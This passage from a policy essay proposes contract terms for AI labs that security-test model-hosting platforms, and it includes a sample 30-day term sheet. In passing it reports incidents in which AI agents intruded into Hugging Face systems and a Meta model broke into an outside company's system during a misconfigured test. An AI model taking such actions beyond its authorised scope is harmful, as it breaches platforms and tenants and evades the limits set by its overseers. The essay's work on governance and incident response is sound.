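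The agreement can bar testers from working on competing projects for several months after the test, but only while they work for the lab. California courts generally won't enforce agreements that stop people from taking a job with a competitor, and many labs are based there. Testers who change jobs still have a duty to keep secrets.

### What the lab may do with what it learns

A ban on training should cover agent traces, summaries and test results as well as the original files. The agreement should also forbid the lab from using the material to choose between versions of a model. A lab that ran six versions on a rival's private benchmark and released the best one would have gained from the benchmark without training on it.

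The platform can place random markers in its test files and later check whether the lab's models can complete them. If a model completes a long random marker, it was almost certainly trained on it. But a model may fail even if it was trained on the marker, because the marker appeared too rarely to be memorised, so the platform still needs a right to inspect the lab's training records.

Technology companies' non-disclosure agreements often include a residuals clause, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff remember without looking at the files. The clause protects honest employees, but it would defeat most of the agreement's purpose if the shared material included a competitor's training method. Hugging Face's standard terms contain a broad version that leaves Hugging Face free to use know-how learned at any time. A testing agreement should let both sides reuse general security skills,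 but not specific facts about the platform's systems or tenants.

Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that companies increasingly want guaranteed control over their data. The agreement's deletion clause should therefore list every company that may hold a copy of the data. Hugging Face, for example, promises in *Security & Compliance* not to store prompts or answers that it routes to outside providers, but refers customers to each provider's data policy. An independent reviewer should keep one encrypted copy of the test records for a limited time, because deleting everything would also delete any evidence of a breach.

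The platform should own findings about its systems, so that the lab cannot sell them or use them in advertising. The lab can reasonably keep general lessons about how its own model behaved. If the testers find a flaw in another company's software, neither side should be able to withhold it from that company.

### When something goes wrong

Notice periods should start when someone first suspects a problem, because a company can spend weeks confirming one. The first message can be very short. In July, a server name and a few credentials were enough to show OpenAI and Hugging Face that they were investigating the same intrusion.

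The agreement should list the acceptable reasons for redacting the published report, such as protecting a working credential, an unrepaired flaw, a tenant's data or a trade secret. The report should state the reason at each redaction. These terms would be stricter than those for METR and Redwood Research, which let OpenAI remove almost anything that was not already public. eWeek points out that researchers could study the July agents without seeing live passwords or ready-made attack instructions, so readers would lose little if these were removed.

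Neither side should need the other's permission to report a suspected crime. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted in July that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement after OpenAI came forward. A contract should not pressure a platform to withdraw such a complaint. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals who confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

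The agreement should make the lab responsible for its contractors' mistakes as well as its own. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes how one of Meta's models broke into an outside company's system after an independent testing firm set up the test incorrectly. If the contract doesn't assign responsibility, the lab and the testing firm could blame each other, delaying a resolution for the victim.

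Losses from a leak are hard to prove, so the companies can agree on a fixed payment for certain breaches, such as letting an unlisted person open confidential data. American courts generally enforce such a payment if it was a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, but not if it is a punishment. Insurance makes it more likely that the company at fault can pay, but the platform should check that the policy covers damage by AI agents.

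### A sample term sheet for a 30-day test

Suppose a lab offers to test the service a hub uses to run its tenants' models. Two of the tenants, Company A and Company B, compete with the lab. The figures below are illustrative.

| Term | Sample content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether one tenant can read another's files or prompts through the service |
| Scope | A copy of the service with four fake tenants, and no connection to the live service or the internet |
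| Timetable | Set-up on days 1–4, testing on days 5–20, repairs and retests on days 21–30 |
| Real tenants | All their files and logs are off limits; the hub tells them the lab's name and the dates 14 days before the start |
| People | Six named testers, who do no work on model development, pricing or sales during the test or for six months afterwards |
| AI tools | One released model, running on machines set aside for the test, in an account that only the six testers can open |
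| Training and competitive use | No training, choosing between models or product development with anything from the test |
| Residual knowledge | Testers may reuse general skills, but no fact about the hub or its tenants |
| Deletion | The testers' copies by day 37 and the lab's automatic logs by day 60; an independent reviewer keeps one encrypted copy for a year |
| Findings | The hub owns them; flaws in other companies' software go to the maker within two days |
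| Notice | One hour if testers see real data or leave the scope, and 24 hours for a serious flaw; the hub warns an affected tenant within 24 hours |
| Publication | A summary by day 120; each side has ten days to request cuts, and the reviewer settles disputes within five |
| Authorities | Either side may report a suspected crime or safety incident without permission |
| Audit | The reviewer checks logins and connections every week, then searches for leftover copies on day 61 |
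| Liability | The lab pays up to $20 million to each affected tenant, with no limit for deliberate misuse, and $250,000 to the hub for each unlisted person who opens confidential data |
| Insurance | $40 million, with proof before day 1 |
| Termination | The hub can stop the test immediately without giving a reason; the lab can leave with a day's notice; confidentiality lasts five years, or longer for information that is still a trade secret |

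The lab has until day 60 to delete its automatic logs because labs commonly keep prompts for up to 30 days, so a prompt sent on day 30 could remain until day 60. An earlier deadline would work only if the lab switched off retention for the account. The lab must also agree not to keep flagged prompts for longer. If it needs them to investigate misuse, the reviewer can hold them.

Each tenant has its own liability limit because a shared one could run out. If A and B each proved a loss of $15 million, a single $20 million limit would leave $10 million unpaid. With separate limits, the lab would owe the full $30 million, which the insurance could cover. A and B have not signed the agreement, so it should expressly give affected tenants the right to enforce these promises in court.

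The reviewer has a lot of power under these terms, so the hub and the lab should choose the reviewer together and share the cost. The reviewer should disclose any work for either company. A hub that cannot find a suitable reviewer could still run the test on artificial data, but it would be much less sure what the lab kept.

### Can a contract do enough?

The most serious objection is that a contract cannot undo a leak, since no court can make researchers forget a stolen method. The best way to address this is to share less. In the sample test, A's and B's models are not on the test machines, so the contract only has to deal with an accident. Requiring a quick warning can reduce the harm by giving the platform time to replace credentials. If a lab says it can test only with a competitor's real model, the platform should normally refuse unless that competitor agrees.

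Small platforms may also lack the bargaining power to get these terms. A lab with thousands of customers can offer its standard contract and refuse to change it. But a platform can hire an ordinary security firm instead, and its larger tenants may support its demands because their own secrets are at risk. A platform that can win only a few concessions should insist on artificial data, a training ban and the right to stop the test. An industry body could publish a template agreement to spare each platform the cost of drafting one.

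Legislation could do more for small platforms, because a lab cannot negotiate below a legal minimum. The GDPR already requires a written contract when one company processes personal data for another, and that contract must include promises such as confidentiality and deletion or return of the data. Lawmakers could require similar promises when an outsider gets access to tenants' weights, code or private benchmarks. Labs may not oppose every new rule. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to add to its AI safety law, SB 53. However, laws would take years to write and could become outdated, while the parties can revise a contract before the next test.

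Negotiation can be too slow in an emergency, as the failed 2026 deal between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. A lab and a platform can avoid this delay by signing a short incident-response agreement beforehand. It could let two named people at each company start an exchange by telephone. At first, they would share only indicators of compromise, for use only in that investigation. Sharing traces or customers' files would need a further decision. The companies should rehearse the process once a year, because the named people may have left or changed their numbers. If they discover that another company is involved, as OpenAI was in July, they can offer it the same short terms.

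Confidentiality can also hide failures from the public. Fortune reported that AI executives called on OpenAI in July to release far more about the intrusion. An agreement with a broad secrecy clause would have given OpenAI another reason to refuse. A fixed publication date, stated reasons for every redaction and an unrestricted right to report to authorities would make concealment harder. The public would still see less than the companies do, but publishing everything could expose tenants who had no part in the failure.

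A neutral intermediary could help with all four problems by holding model agreements, receiving evidence in an emergency and deciding what to publish. Advisers did some of this work when they checked the main findings of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but OpenAI had engaged them. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three labs hope to launch a standards body by early 2027 without government oversight. That body could write useful rules, but a platform that hosts those labs' competitors would have good reason not to give it those competitors' secrets. A better intermediary would have platforms and smaller developers on its board, and would hold as little raw data as possible to avoid becoming an attractive target.
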